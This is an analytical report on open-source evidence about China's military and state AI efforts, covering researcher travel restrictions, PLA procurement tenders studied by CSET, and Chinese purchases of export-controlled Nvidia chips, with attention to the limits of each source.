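China has long controlled the travel of its nuclear scientists. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* reports that it also restricted senior researchers at public institutions and the heads of state-owned companies. Many of those people had nothing to do with secret weapons, so travel restrictions are not necessarily evidence of a secret project.

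Commercial motives are enough to explain the new rules. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, assumes that they protect trade secrets. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) adds that officials worried more about losing people and technology after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced Meta to undo. A government without a hidden program would still have had good reason to keep its best engineers at home. The rules also apply to famous founders, whose companies are not secret.

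A restriction on someone unexpected would be better evidence, for example if a mathematician at a provincial university suddenly needed the same permission as DeepSeek's founder. But China doesn't publish the names of the people it restricts, so such a case would probably become known only through a leak.

The rules make other signals less useful. If most of China's leading AI researchers stop attending foreign conferences, the absence of the few who have joined a secret project will no longer stand out.

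### When AI does more of the research

Hiring is a useful signal only if a program needs to hire people. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, could reduce that need.

Suppose a project would once have needed 300 people, who spent half their time on tasks that an agent could attempt. If agents completed half of that work, the project would need 225 people, plus enough people to check the agents' work. A commercial company might keep all 300 and do more research, but a hidden program has a strong reason to keep its staff small.

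Automation could also change which skills employers advertise for. For example, if agents learned to monitor training runs before they could write the code that serves models to users, advertisements for monitoring work would become rare first. Analysts who keep searching for the old job titles could mistake this for a decline in activity.

The agents need computing power, though. If each of the 225 people used $2,000 of AI a day, the bill over 250 working days would be $500,000 a person, or more than $110 million in total. A hidden program could not easily buy that much from an outside company without revealing its work to that company, so it would have to run its own models on its own chips. Some of the evidence would then move from job boards to purchases of hardware and electricity. Programs without such capable agents will still have to recruit as before.

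### Privacy and suspicion

People post their work histories online to find work or meet colleagues, and few expect an intelligence analyst to study them. In the European Union, data-protection law generally applies to personal data even when it is public, although it makes allowances for research and doesn't cover member states' national security work. China's Personal Information Protection Law also applies to foreign organizations that analyze the behavior of people in China. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that hiQ Labs probably didn't break the main anti-hacking law by collecting public LinkedIn profiles, but the company later lost to LinkedIn for violating the site's terms.

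Privacy rules can limit how much data analysts can collect, as well as how they use it. Beijing imposed stricter rules on job boards in May 2021 after a large data breach, and Gehlhaus and colleagues think these rules partly explain why they couldn't collect more advertisements.

Defenders of the method reply that most of the work doesn't require names. An analyst can count vacancies by employer, or the share of a team that trained abroad, and then delete the personal records. That is a good answer for studies of national talent, but a search for a hidden program tries to find out where particular specialists have gone, so it has to keep their names at least until someone has checked them.

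The more serious objection is that such searches cast suspicion on people because of their ethnicity. The usual example is the US Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and technology theft. Several of its best-known cases instead concerned academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later, after learning that the Energy Department had not required the disclosures.

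In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted nearly 150 defendants in cases under the China Initiative. Almost 90 percent were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted only about a quarter. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 72 percent of whom said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, but even a much smaller share would be a serious problem for a country that relies on these scientists.

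The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no evidence that prosecutors acted out of bias, though he accepted that the program had created a harmful impression of bias. The initiative's defenders argue that an effort aimed at the Chinese government was bound to involve many people with links to China, and that many of those not convicted were abroad and never stood trial. They can also point to Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, whom a jury convicted of lying about taking part in the Thousand Talents Plan.

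These replies don't deal with the errors in the data. Software is more likely to confuse people whose names look alike in Latin letters, so it will give false histories to Chinese researchers more often than to most others. Zegart and Johnston's study shows how such errors could do harm. It names researchers who studied in America and went home, and describes them as following a "state-aligned" pattern, although affiliations can't show whether the state had any part in the decision. An official who used these histories to screen visa applicants might question DeepSeek's engineers about years in America that belonged to someone else.

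## What do the Chinese military's public tenders say about its AI?

The PLA's purchasing notices are far more informative about its own AI work than job advertisements, which revealed little. Chinese military units and state defence companies publish tens of thousands of these notices a year, and CSET has based three large studies of military AI on them.

### How the PLA buys

One purchase can produce several notices. A military unit may first announce a planned purchase or publish its requirements. It then asks for prices or invites bids. After choosing a supplier, it may publish an award notice, which can list the closest losing bidders as well as the winner. If the unit considers only one company, it publishes a sole-source notice instead.

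Secret purchases can also appear on public websites. The South China Morning Post reports that the PLA's arms-buying office, the Equipment Development Department, released more than 2,000 projects on its website, 531 of which involved classified information. The public may see little more than the titles of such projects. Liu, a reporter for the same newspaper, described two notices that the PLA had marked confidential on its equipment website. Anyone could read their titles, one of which was "procurement plan for airborne laser attack pod".

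Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, collected 66,207 notices that appeared between late March and early December 2020. About a quarter were confidential or secret, but the share varied greatly by type of notice.

| Type of notice | Number | Confidential or secret |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement (what the buyer needs) | 5,620 | 52% |
| Invitation to bid | 10,691 | 30% |
| Award, competitive or sole-source | 21,086 | 12% |
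| Inquiry | 12,931 | 5% |

The PLA was much more willing to reveal whom it had paid than to describe what it needed.

Even the open notices leave out details. Buyers often write "a certain type" instead of naming a weapon, as in a contract for a "Ground Control Simulation System for a Certain Type of UAV". In other notices, the PLA replaced words with a few Xs. According to CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, CSET also replaced some details, such as phone numbers, with longer rows of Xs, so the number of Xs shows who removed the text.

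"PLA contract" is also a misleading term, because official records include state-owned defence companies in the military. The largest buyer of AI-related equipment in the 2020 data was the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), which makes missiles, satellites and drones. It placed 82 of the 343 contracts, more than any branch of the armed forces.

### Why it publishes, and what it leaves out

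China's state defence companies have struggled to develop the software that the PLA wants, and for decades the government has tried to bring civilian companies into military work. It calls the current version of this policy military-civil fusion. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) think the PLA publishes such specific requests at least partly to reach these companies. A start-up that makes image-recognition software, for example, may have no military contacts to tell it about projects it could bid for.

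Companies have good reasons to bid even on small contracts. McFaul and colleagues note that registered military suppliers can receive subsidies and gain prestige. Doing well on a public contract can also lead to invitation-only or sole-source work, which is often more profitable than civilian sales.

If a company wins a public tender for a small trial and then receives a private order for the full system, the public record will include only the trial. Major weapons are also mostly missing, because the PLA has usually bought them from state companies without competition. A military laboratory that writes its own software may not need to publish anything.

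### The contracts of 2020

Fedasiuk and colleagues searched 18,354 open award notices for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm". They found 523 matches and removed 180 that had no clear connection to AI, such as intelligent welding systems. The remaining 343 contracts made up 1.9 percent of the open awards.

About a third of these contracts (121) were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, and 38 were for maintenance and logistics. Only 15 were for command and control, and 14 were for software that recognizes targets. These categories are rough. When the researchers had an AI research assistant called Elicit label the contracts too, its labels matched theirs in only half the cases. After they reconsidered some of their own labels, the match rose to 62 percent.

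It is also unclear how much AI the military was buying. Chinese suppliers use "intelligent" loosely, and Fedasiuk and colleagues could not tell whether many of the vehicles used machine learning. The contracts ranged from $1,300 for an "intelligent" alarm with sound and lights to $3 million for a system to manage data from drones.

Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment, which is the study's largest figure and probably its least reliable. They took the official defence budget of $209 billion, assumed that 41 percent of it went on equipment, and took 1.9 percent of that. They called the estimate a floor because it left out research spending and the largest AI projects were probably secret.

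However, 1.9 percent is AI's share of the number of contracts, not of their value. The AI contracts with known prices averaged about $240,000, while the equipment budget also pays for warships and fighter aircraft. AI's share of the money could easily have been much lower, so the true figure may be below the supposed floor. The priced contracts the researchers found totaled about $49 million over eight months.

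The list of suppliers is more solid evidence. The notices named 273 suppliers, 166 of them private companies. Most had won a single contract, and only 22 faced specific US trade or investment restrictions. A US official who watched only the restricted companies would have missed most of the PLA's AI suppliers.

### Who won the contracts in 2023 and 2024

McFaul and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, published in September 2025. They found 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024.

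They first searched for several hundred terms, including "neural network", "swarm" and "large model". They then compared classifications by OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini with two more lists of title words, one suggesting AI and the other suggesting something else, and settled disagreements by hand.

The lists were crude. "Software", "server" and "simulation" counted as signs of AI, while "equipment", "communication" and "construction" counted as signs of something else. Many titles contain words of both kinds. The Chinese title of one contract that McFaul and colleagues discuss, for a $5.1 million information system, includes both "big data" and "construction". They do not explain in their published method which list takes priority in such a case.

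The definition of "AI-related" was also very broad, covering hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI as well as the collection and labeling of data. Chengdu JOUAV, a drone maker, was one of the most successful private suppliers, with 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related technology. The 2,857 notices are therefore better evidence of the PLA's interest in drones, data and software in general than of how much AI it owns.

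The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That is roughly $268 million a year, not much more than the $216 million that Z.ai alone spent on computing for research and development over a similar period. The PLA's money also had to cover drones, simulators and sensors from hundreds of suppliers, so contracts like these could not have paid for a frontier AI program as well.

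McFaul and colleagues conclude that the PLA significantly expanded its AI-related purchasing. They lacked some notices from early 2023, so the fairest comparison is between May to December 2023 and the same months of 2024. The number of awards rose 20 percent, from 1,039 to 1,249 (the study's text gives 16 percent), and their total value rose 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

This is modest growth for anything related to AI, and some of it may not reflect more AI purchases. The number of notices would also rise if more units started publishing their awards, or if suppliers began describing ordinary software as intelligent. A single year-on-year comparison can't separate these explanations.

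In total, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. (An appendix gives 1,747, which may be the number before the researchers combined subsidiaries with their parent companies.) The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won at least two.

| Type of supplier | Organizations | Total of known prices | Average known price | Awards with no price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
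| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

Nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations were companies that reported no state ownership, which CSET calls nontraditional vendors. Two-thirds of them had started business after 2010, and together they won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups.

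Most of the money, however, went to state-owned companies, which received about 63 percent of the known value, while the nontraditional vendors received 26 percent. The vendors with the most contracts were also older defence organizations. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92, and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which makes military radar and command systems, won 90. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20.

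A company that reports no state ownership may still be close to the state. Until 2021, iFlytek Digital belonged to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that has helped build government surveillance systems. Its new owners were iFlytek executives. Another nontraditional vendor, the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, received large investments from two regional governments, and its founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft design institute. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of these companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden links to the state.

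The sample probably also exaggerates the role of such companies. If the PLA publishes notices partly to attract outsiders, outsiders will win a larger share of the contracts it publishes than of those it doesn't. McFaul and colleagues accept that their sample is not representative and that state companies are still protected from competition for major weapons, but they suggest that military-civil fusion may be producing results. Yoram Evron, whom they cite, argued in 2021 that China's procurement reforms had achieved only limited success. Open award notices can't settle this question, because the contracts that would support Evron's view are the least likely to appear in them.

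A comparison of success rates is even weaker evidence of competition. According to the notices, each of the three groups won 61 to 63 percent of the contracts it bid for. McFaul and colleagues think this challenges the view that state companies face little competition. But a notice lists at most three bidders, so many losers may be missing. The comparison also covers only organizations that won at least twice, and any group chosen for winning will have a high success rate.

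The results for universities are more useful for finding undisclosed military work. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute keeps a tracker that rates Chinese universities by the risk their defence links pose. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, 29 had a high or very high rating, but 14 had a medium or low rating and eight were not in the tracker.

The search found military work at universities that an existing watch list had overlooked or considered fairly safe. East China Normal University, which had a low risk rating, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which was not on the list, won three, including one for a prototype that helps a swarm of unmanned vehicles navigate together. These are small projects, and the universities had not necessarily tried to hide them.

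### What the military asked for

Award notices usually reveal little about a product beyond its name, so for *China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026), Probasco and colleagues studied the requests that buyers issue before they choose a supplier. They used the same method to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. A language model translated the requests into English, and the researchers read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese when they analyzed a request. They concentrated on systems for command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

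Many of the requests were for decision-support software, which helps commanders understand a situation and choose what to do. One buyer wanted a system to collect reports of certain kinds of events, sort them by time and place, and predict what would happen next. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues suggest that such software particularly appeals to the PLA because its leaders distrust their own officers' judgment.

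Fedasiuk and colleagues found only 15 contracts for command and control in 2020, but they counted awards, while the later study examined requests and used a much longer list of search terms. The apparent large increase since then may mean that the PLA has become more interested in these systems, or it may have been asking for them all along.

At sea, the PLA wanted help finding ships and submarines. Buyers asked for software to recognize submarines from sonar recordings, improve torpedo homing and combine data from several sensors into three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. Others wanted to predict water temperatures at different depths, which affect how sonar works, or to learn normal shipping patterns from the position signals that most vessels broadcast. Fishing fleets and weather services could use much of this too. Probasco and colleagues reasonably assumed a military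 or security purpose because the PLA was the buyer, although navies also need ordinary weather forecasts.

The requests about space are harder to interpret. Some buyers wanted software to work out a satellite's orbit, spot unusual changes in it or estimate what the satellite could do. These tasks are useful for attacking satellites, but also for avoiding collisions and protecting one's own. The Chinese word 目标 can mean either "target" or "object", and the notices were often too short to show which the buyer meant. In some, "algorithm" might refer to ordinary orbital calculations with no AI. Probasco and colleagues included the doubtful cases, so their account may overstate the PLA's use of AI in space.

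The requests for deepfakes (realistic fake images, video and audio) leave less doubt. One buyer asked for an "intelligent deepfake system" with a searchable library of material in at least ten languages. The system would replace people's faces and heads in videos and generate artificial scenes with speech. Another buyer asked for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet. The PLA also wanted to detect other people's fakes, and one request specified four detection models and three sets of test data.

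For cyber operations, buyers wanted software to detect intruders, lure them into decoy systems and trace them to their source. One request concerned tests of encryption methods, apparently including MISTY1, which the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as current ones. That is possible, but a researcher might also include MISTY1 in any broad test because it is a well-known published method.

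Much of the surveillance seems aimed at people on or near Chinese bases. One buyer wanted more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another asked for a tool to scan thousands of people's social media posts to find out whether they gambled online or used software to bypass internet controls. The request did not make clear whether these people were soldiers.

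Some buyers also named American chips or asked for DeepSeek's language models. None of the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe was for training a frontier model. This is weak evidence that the PLA has no such project, partly because Probasco and colleagues left most semiconductor requests to a later study.

Probasco and colleagues did not count how many requests fell into each category, because many notices were vague or covered several tasks. Their study can therefore show that the PLA asked for deepfakes, but not how much priority it gave them. The researchers also don't identify the individual notices, which are sensitive and no longer online, but they invite readers to contact them. Outsiders could check the labels in the 2020 study because CSET had published all 343 award notices, but they can't easily do this for the later study.

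However, others can collect their own tenders. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) draws on more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. CSET has also continued to use its collection, which McFaul and Bresnick drew on in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) to argue for tighter restrictions on chips.

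### From a request to a working system

Suppose a naval institute orders software that recognizes submarines from sonar recordings. The software may arrive late or fail its tests, and even a successful prototype may never reach a ship. The public would normally see only the request and perhaps the contract award.

Many of the requests required delivery within three to six months, and their budgets were often small. Probasco and colleagues think most of these projects were trials or prototypes, and that the PLA wanted to find out quickly what worked. This is plausible for new software, but short deadlines are also normal for existing products such as cameras or commercial drones, which a supplier can deliver within three months without developing anything.

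Many notices also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years. A younger company could take part in those tenders only by working through an older one, which is odd if the PLA's main aim is to find new ideas.

Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests from the same two years would not give the share of projects that went ahead. One project can produce several requests, such as an announcement of intent followed by an open tender, and some awards for late 2024 requests would have appeared in 2025. The PLA may also have kept some awards secret. To measure how many projects went ahead, researchers would have to match each request with its award, and neither study did this.

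None of the requests was for a major weapons system, which fits the PLA's practice of buying such weapons from state companies. The notices therefore can't show whether the PLA has built AI into its newest missiles or submarines. They may show some of the parts, but a contract for a target-recognition algorithm could be a step towards an autonomous weapon or a university exercise that ends with a report.

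Some of the systems may also not work well. According to The Decoder, the researchers think the PLA has little combat experience and lacks much of the data needed to train military AI, such as classified images of foreign equipment and recordings of enemy radar. Fedasiuk and colleagues found the same shortage of radar data in 2021. Even if a company can write target-recognition software in six months, it can't easily obtain the thousands of recordings of American submarines needed to train it.

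Sometimes other evidence shows that a supplier's product did reach the armed forces. Sichuan Tengden sold its TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system. They are confident that the PLA uses the drone because it has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Tengden's six AI-related contracts alone would not have established that.

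## What do Chinese tenders show about restricted chips and language models?

When a tender names a chip, such as the Nvidia H100, anyone can look up the chip's speed and the US rules on selling it. Outsiders can then spot possible breaches of export controls and roughly estimate what the buyer could do with the hardware. Software is harder to assess because few tenders describe it precisely enough for outsiders to know what the buyer will get.

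### The US rules on AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed several weaker chips to comply with the rules, but the US government later restricted those too.

| Nvidia chip | What it is | Start of US restrictions on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia's leading AI chip from 2020 | 2022 |
| H100 | The A100's successor | 2022 |
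| A800 and H800 | Versions of the A100 and H100 for China, with slower links between chips | 2023 |
| H20 | A much slower chip for China | 2025 |
| H200 | An H100 with more and faster memory | 2023, when Nvidia announced it; eased in January 2026 |

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, presumed that it would refuse a licence for such chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers each application for the H200, or for a less advanced chip, on its merits. The chip must already be on commercial sale in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test it before shipment. The number sent to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The Chinese recipient must also prevent unauthorized parties from using the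 chips remotely.

Organizations on the Entity List don't benefit from this change. The exporter must certify that the sale complies with the separate rules on who may receive US goods, and the bureau by default still refuses licences for transfers between Chinese organizations. An H200 can therefore enter China legally, but it is still illegal for a dealer to resell it to a listed university.

An analyst who finds a listed institute's subsidiary buying chips can't assume that the institute's restrictions apply to the subsidiary. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the Entity List's limits to affiliates of listed organizations, but it suspended that rule two months later. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

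Chinese companies can also use chips outside China. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even at one of its foreign offices. A Chinese company could still rent computing from someone else's data center in Malaysia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule of 16 November meant to prevent this. Data centers and exporters must check whether their customers have owners in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

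The next day Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100 and H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter, according to *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026). Because so many were sold legally, an H200 in a Chinese tender is no longer evidence of smuggling by itself. An analyst also has to know who the buyer is and which rules applied on the day of purchase.

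### Purchases by universities

The clearest case of a buyer on the US Entity List comes from the Reuters article *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), which is based on a review of 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026. One record came from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The United States put the university on the list in 2001 and has refused it most licences since 2019.

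On 21 October the university published a record of buying two H200s for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). Reuters could find no contact details for the seller, a Chinese company called Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology. The university also signed five contracts in 2026 to rent computing on Nvidia chips. The table shows the main findings, some of which appear only in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026), a fuller version of the same story.

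| Buyer | Chips | Price in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical, management school | Two H200s | 874,700 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | Two rentals of eight-chip H200 servers, seven months each | 441,700 and 441,000 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, another institute | Rental of at least 24 A100s | 375,000 |
| Beihang University | Four A800s | 489,000 |
| Shenzhen University | Three H100s | 769,800 |
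| Wuhan University of Technology | A server with one H100 | 355,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | Four A100s | 344,000 |
| A public institution in Shenzhen | Six A100s | 484,800 |

If the cybersecurity school rented one eight-chip server full time for seven months, it received about 41,000 chip-hours and paid nearly 11 yuan for each. Another notice offered H800s to the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences at 10 yuan per chip-hour. The two prices are close enough to suggest that each of the school's contracts did cover one server, rented full time. On that assumption, Northwestern Polytechnical rented about 56 chips in all, compared with the two that it bought.

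Renting was also far cheaper. The management school paid about as much for one H200 as the cybersecurity school paid to use eight for seven months, although the purchase price may include other equipment. If prices stay like this, more buyers will probably rent, and tenders will then reveal less about where the chips are. The records Baptista examined gave little information about where the chips came from or where the rented servers were located.

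The dates are better evidence of whether the chips were licensed. The cybersecurity school awarded its H200 contracts in January 2026, the same month the United States relaxed its export rules. Licensed shipments could hardly have reached a Chinese rental company by then, so unless the servers were abroad, the chips had almost certainly entered China without a licence. The two H200s that the management school bought in October could have come from a licensed shipment, but reselling them to a listed university would still have required a separate licence.

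The military benefit of these tenders is harder to judge. The cybersecurity school wanted to adjust existing AI models, and the institute that rented the A100s wanted to simulate structures and fluid flow. Both could be military work at a university that studies missiles, but universities everywhere do the same things for civilian purposes. The link to weapons research is even less clear for a management school.

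Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a smaller purchase that is harder to interpret. In June the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, on the Entity List since 2021, announced the winner of a 148,500 yuan ($22,000) contract for Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop AI computers. The notice gave the quantity only as "one batch". The money would have bought a handful of each at American launch prices of roughly $2,000 and $4,000.

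Nvidia sells the DGX Spark openly in China and makes versions of the RTX 5090 for Chinese customers, but the standard RTX 5090 needs a licence. The notice didn't specify which version, so it's unclear whether ordinary Chinese buyers could have bought the card legally. The center's listing separately restricts what it can buy, and Radio Free Asia reports that US rules barred it from buying either product.

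The notice gave the brand of both products as "Yixin", which belongs to the winning supplier. A program that searched only the brand column for "Nvidia" would have missed the purchase.

### Larger projects

Three days after its story on Northwestern Polytechnical, Reuters reported on much bigger projects in a story that AsiaOne carried as *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). Reuters examined more than 150 tenders, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures, and found projects and equipment deals worth more than 23 billion yuan (over $3 billion) that were designed around restricted Nvidia chips.

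That total covers buildings and power systems as well as chips, and it counts plans and signed contracts along with finished installations. One site in Gansu province was due to install thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but Reuters couldn't establish whether they had arrived. Some other sites were already running.

If the developers spent all 23 billion yuan on H100s at the price Shenzhen University paid, they would get at most about 90,000 chips, or 6 percent of the capacity of the Colossus 2 data center. That many chips in one place could still train a very capable model, but these projects are scattered across China, and the buyers include local governments and universities that announced their plans publicly. The review found a large market for restricted chips but no sign of a secret program.

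Company statements are also limited evidence of whether a company's chips reach China. In August Nvidia said in a filing that export controls had effectively excluded it from China's data-center computing market, but the research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still supplied 34 percent of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Both could be true, because Nvidia was describing its own ability to compete there, and its chips can also reach China through other sellers.

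### What the PLA asked for

Universities with defence ties are a step removed from the armed forces, but McFaul and Bresnick looked at the PLA's own requests in their April 2026 analysis. They report hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, most of them to buy chips outright, and describe a few in detail.

In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen American H100 chips to use with two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. The laboratory planned to use them in research on "electromagnetic-characterization" and "infrared-characterization" modeling, which probably means predicting how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. Such predictions would help in finding aircraft or hiding them. Both models were already available for anyone to download, so the laboratory wanted to run or adapt existing models. DeepSeek-70B is presumably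 the model of that size that DeepSeek released in January, a retrained version of Llama, from the American company Meta.

In July 2025 another buyer requested a server with H20 chips for a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick suggest it could be useful for modeling weapons, but the phrase could describe almost any simulation.

In July 2024, a PLA unit sought to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick treat this as an attempt to reach controlled hardware through an intermediary. They may be right, but the case is weaker because a supplier could have met the requirement with only the V100, a 2017 chip that is too slow to fall under the AI chip rules. The main order was also modest, since about 1,140 processor cores provide 10 million core-hours in a year, and a few dozen ordinary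 servers have that many cores.

The requests for language models are more varied. McFaul and Bresnick found that the PLA has asked for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others.

| Request | What the buyer wanted from the language model |
|---|---|
| Military unit in Anhui province, March 2025 | "Intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence |
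| PLA unit, August 2025 | Translation, answers to questions, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison |
| Undated | Command and control of a group of unmanned vehicles |
| Undated | "Psychological attack" and propaganda |

The Anhui request appeared two months after DeepSeek released R1, so at least some military units follow the commercial market closely and try to buy new products quickly.

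McFaul and Bresnick argue from these requests that limits on chip sales would slow the PLA's adoption of AI. China's best models come from commercial companies, many of those models were trained on American chips, and the PLA then deploys them. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the PLA would have to use worse Chinese models. The researchers who built ChatBIT used one of Meta's models instead. As long as American companies release capable models for anyone to download, PLA units have an alternative, although it may be less suitable for work in Chinese and harder to get approved.

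McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial companies, not the government, are developing China's most capable models. The requests are some evidence for this, because a military with a better model of its own would have less reason to order systems based on DeepSeek's. But the people running a secret project might not share its model with a unit in Anhui, or even tell the unit it existed.

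### Does the PLA rely on American chips?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risks, and that China doesn't need them to build up its military. Huang has a commercial interest in this view, but it is still reasonable, because an army that expects to fight the United States or its allies has to worry about hidden flaws in American hardware and about losing access to spare parts.

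The tenders provide some evidence for both sides. Many of those that McFaul and Bresnick examined required domestic technology, which is consistent with Huang's argument. Beijing has also tried to limit Chinese AI companies' use of foreign chips. But other tenders specified Nvidia chips, so at least some military buyers considered the risk acceptable. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't tell from the documents how widely the PLA uses American chips.

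Some tenders may ask for Nvidia chips and others for Chinese parts because the equipment will be used differently. A laboratory that studies radar signatures may want Nvidia chips because its engineers already know CUDA and a chip failure would do little harm. The designers of a missile or a command post would have much stronger reasons to insist on Chinese parts. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the requirements in tenders for research equipment with those for systems that go to combat units.

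Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission to study the security risks of trade with China. The commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that the commission concluded Beijing is trying to get around export controls to obtain chips for "intelligentised warfare", the PLA's term for building AI into weapons, command and logistics. The commission also found that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trail Nvidia's. Stan reports that it called the resulting gap in computing power "substantial" and attributed it largely to export controls.

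Chinese buyers have a motive to seek American chips because they are better, so the purchases alone don't show that Beijing is directing them. A tender comes from a single buying office, and a management school that buys two H200s may be ignoring national policy, which favors Chinese chips. To show a coordinated effort, an analyst would need evidence that connects the buyers, such as common suppliers or an order from a higher authority.

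The commission's findings may also overlap with WireScreen's earlier analysis of 3,800 records. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, says in its account of the commission's report that procurement records from 2019 to 2025 show PLA-linked units seeking A100s, H100s, H800s and H200s for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI. WireScreen's records cover the same years.

If Huang is right and China's leaders distrust American hardware, they will distrust it most in their most secret projects. Searches for Nvidia's product names would then find laboratories and universities but miss a secret program that ran on Chinese chips. Zhai and colleagues' test on 12,288 apparently Chinese chips shows that running such a program is technically possible on a fairly large scale.

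### Requested, awarded, delivered, used

Reports on these purchases often don't make clear how far each one got. WireScreen titled its study *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips*, while The New York Times gave its article on the same study a more cautious headline, *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). A buyer may seek chips and never receive them.

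| Stage | Evidence that would establish it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | A tender that names the chip | The PLA laboratory's sixteen H100s |
| Awarded | An award notice or signed contract | Northwestern Polytechnical's two H200s |
| Delivered | An acceptance record, or a photograph with serial numbers | The thousands of chips planned for Gansu have not reached this stage in any public record that Reuters found |
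| Used | A paper or company disclosure that describes work on the chips | Reuters found some operators running restricted chips |

Requests can fail for ordinary reasons. Chinese procurement law generally requires buyers to cancel an open tender that attracts fewer than three qualified bidders, though they may then advertise again. Tenders for restricted chips are at risk of this because few suppliers can offer them. A laboratory could advertise three times for the same sixteen H100s and receive none, but adding up its tenders would give 48 chips.

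An award is much stronger evidence, since the buyer has chosen a supplier and agreed a price. Baptista adds that Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil the order before they announce it as the winner. These checks make delivery likely but don't guarantee it, and a small trading firm might win a contract before it has found the chips. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) notes that the university's notice about the H200 purchase doesn't confirm that the cards were delivered or where they came from.

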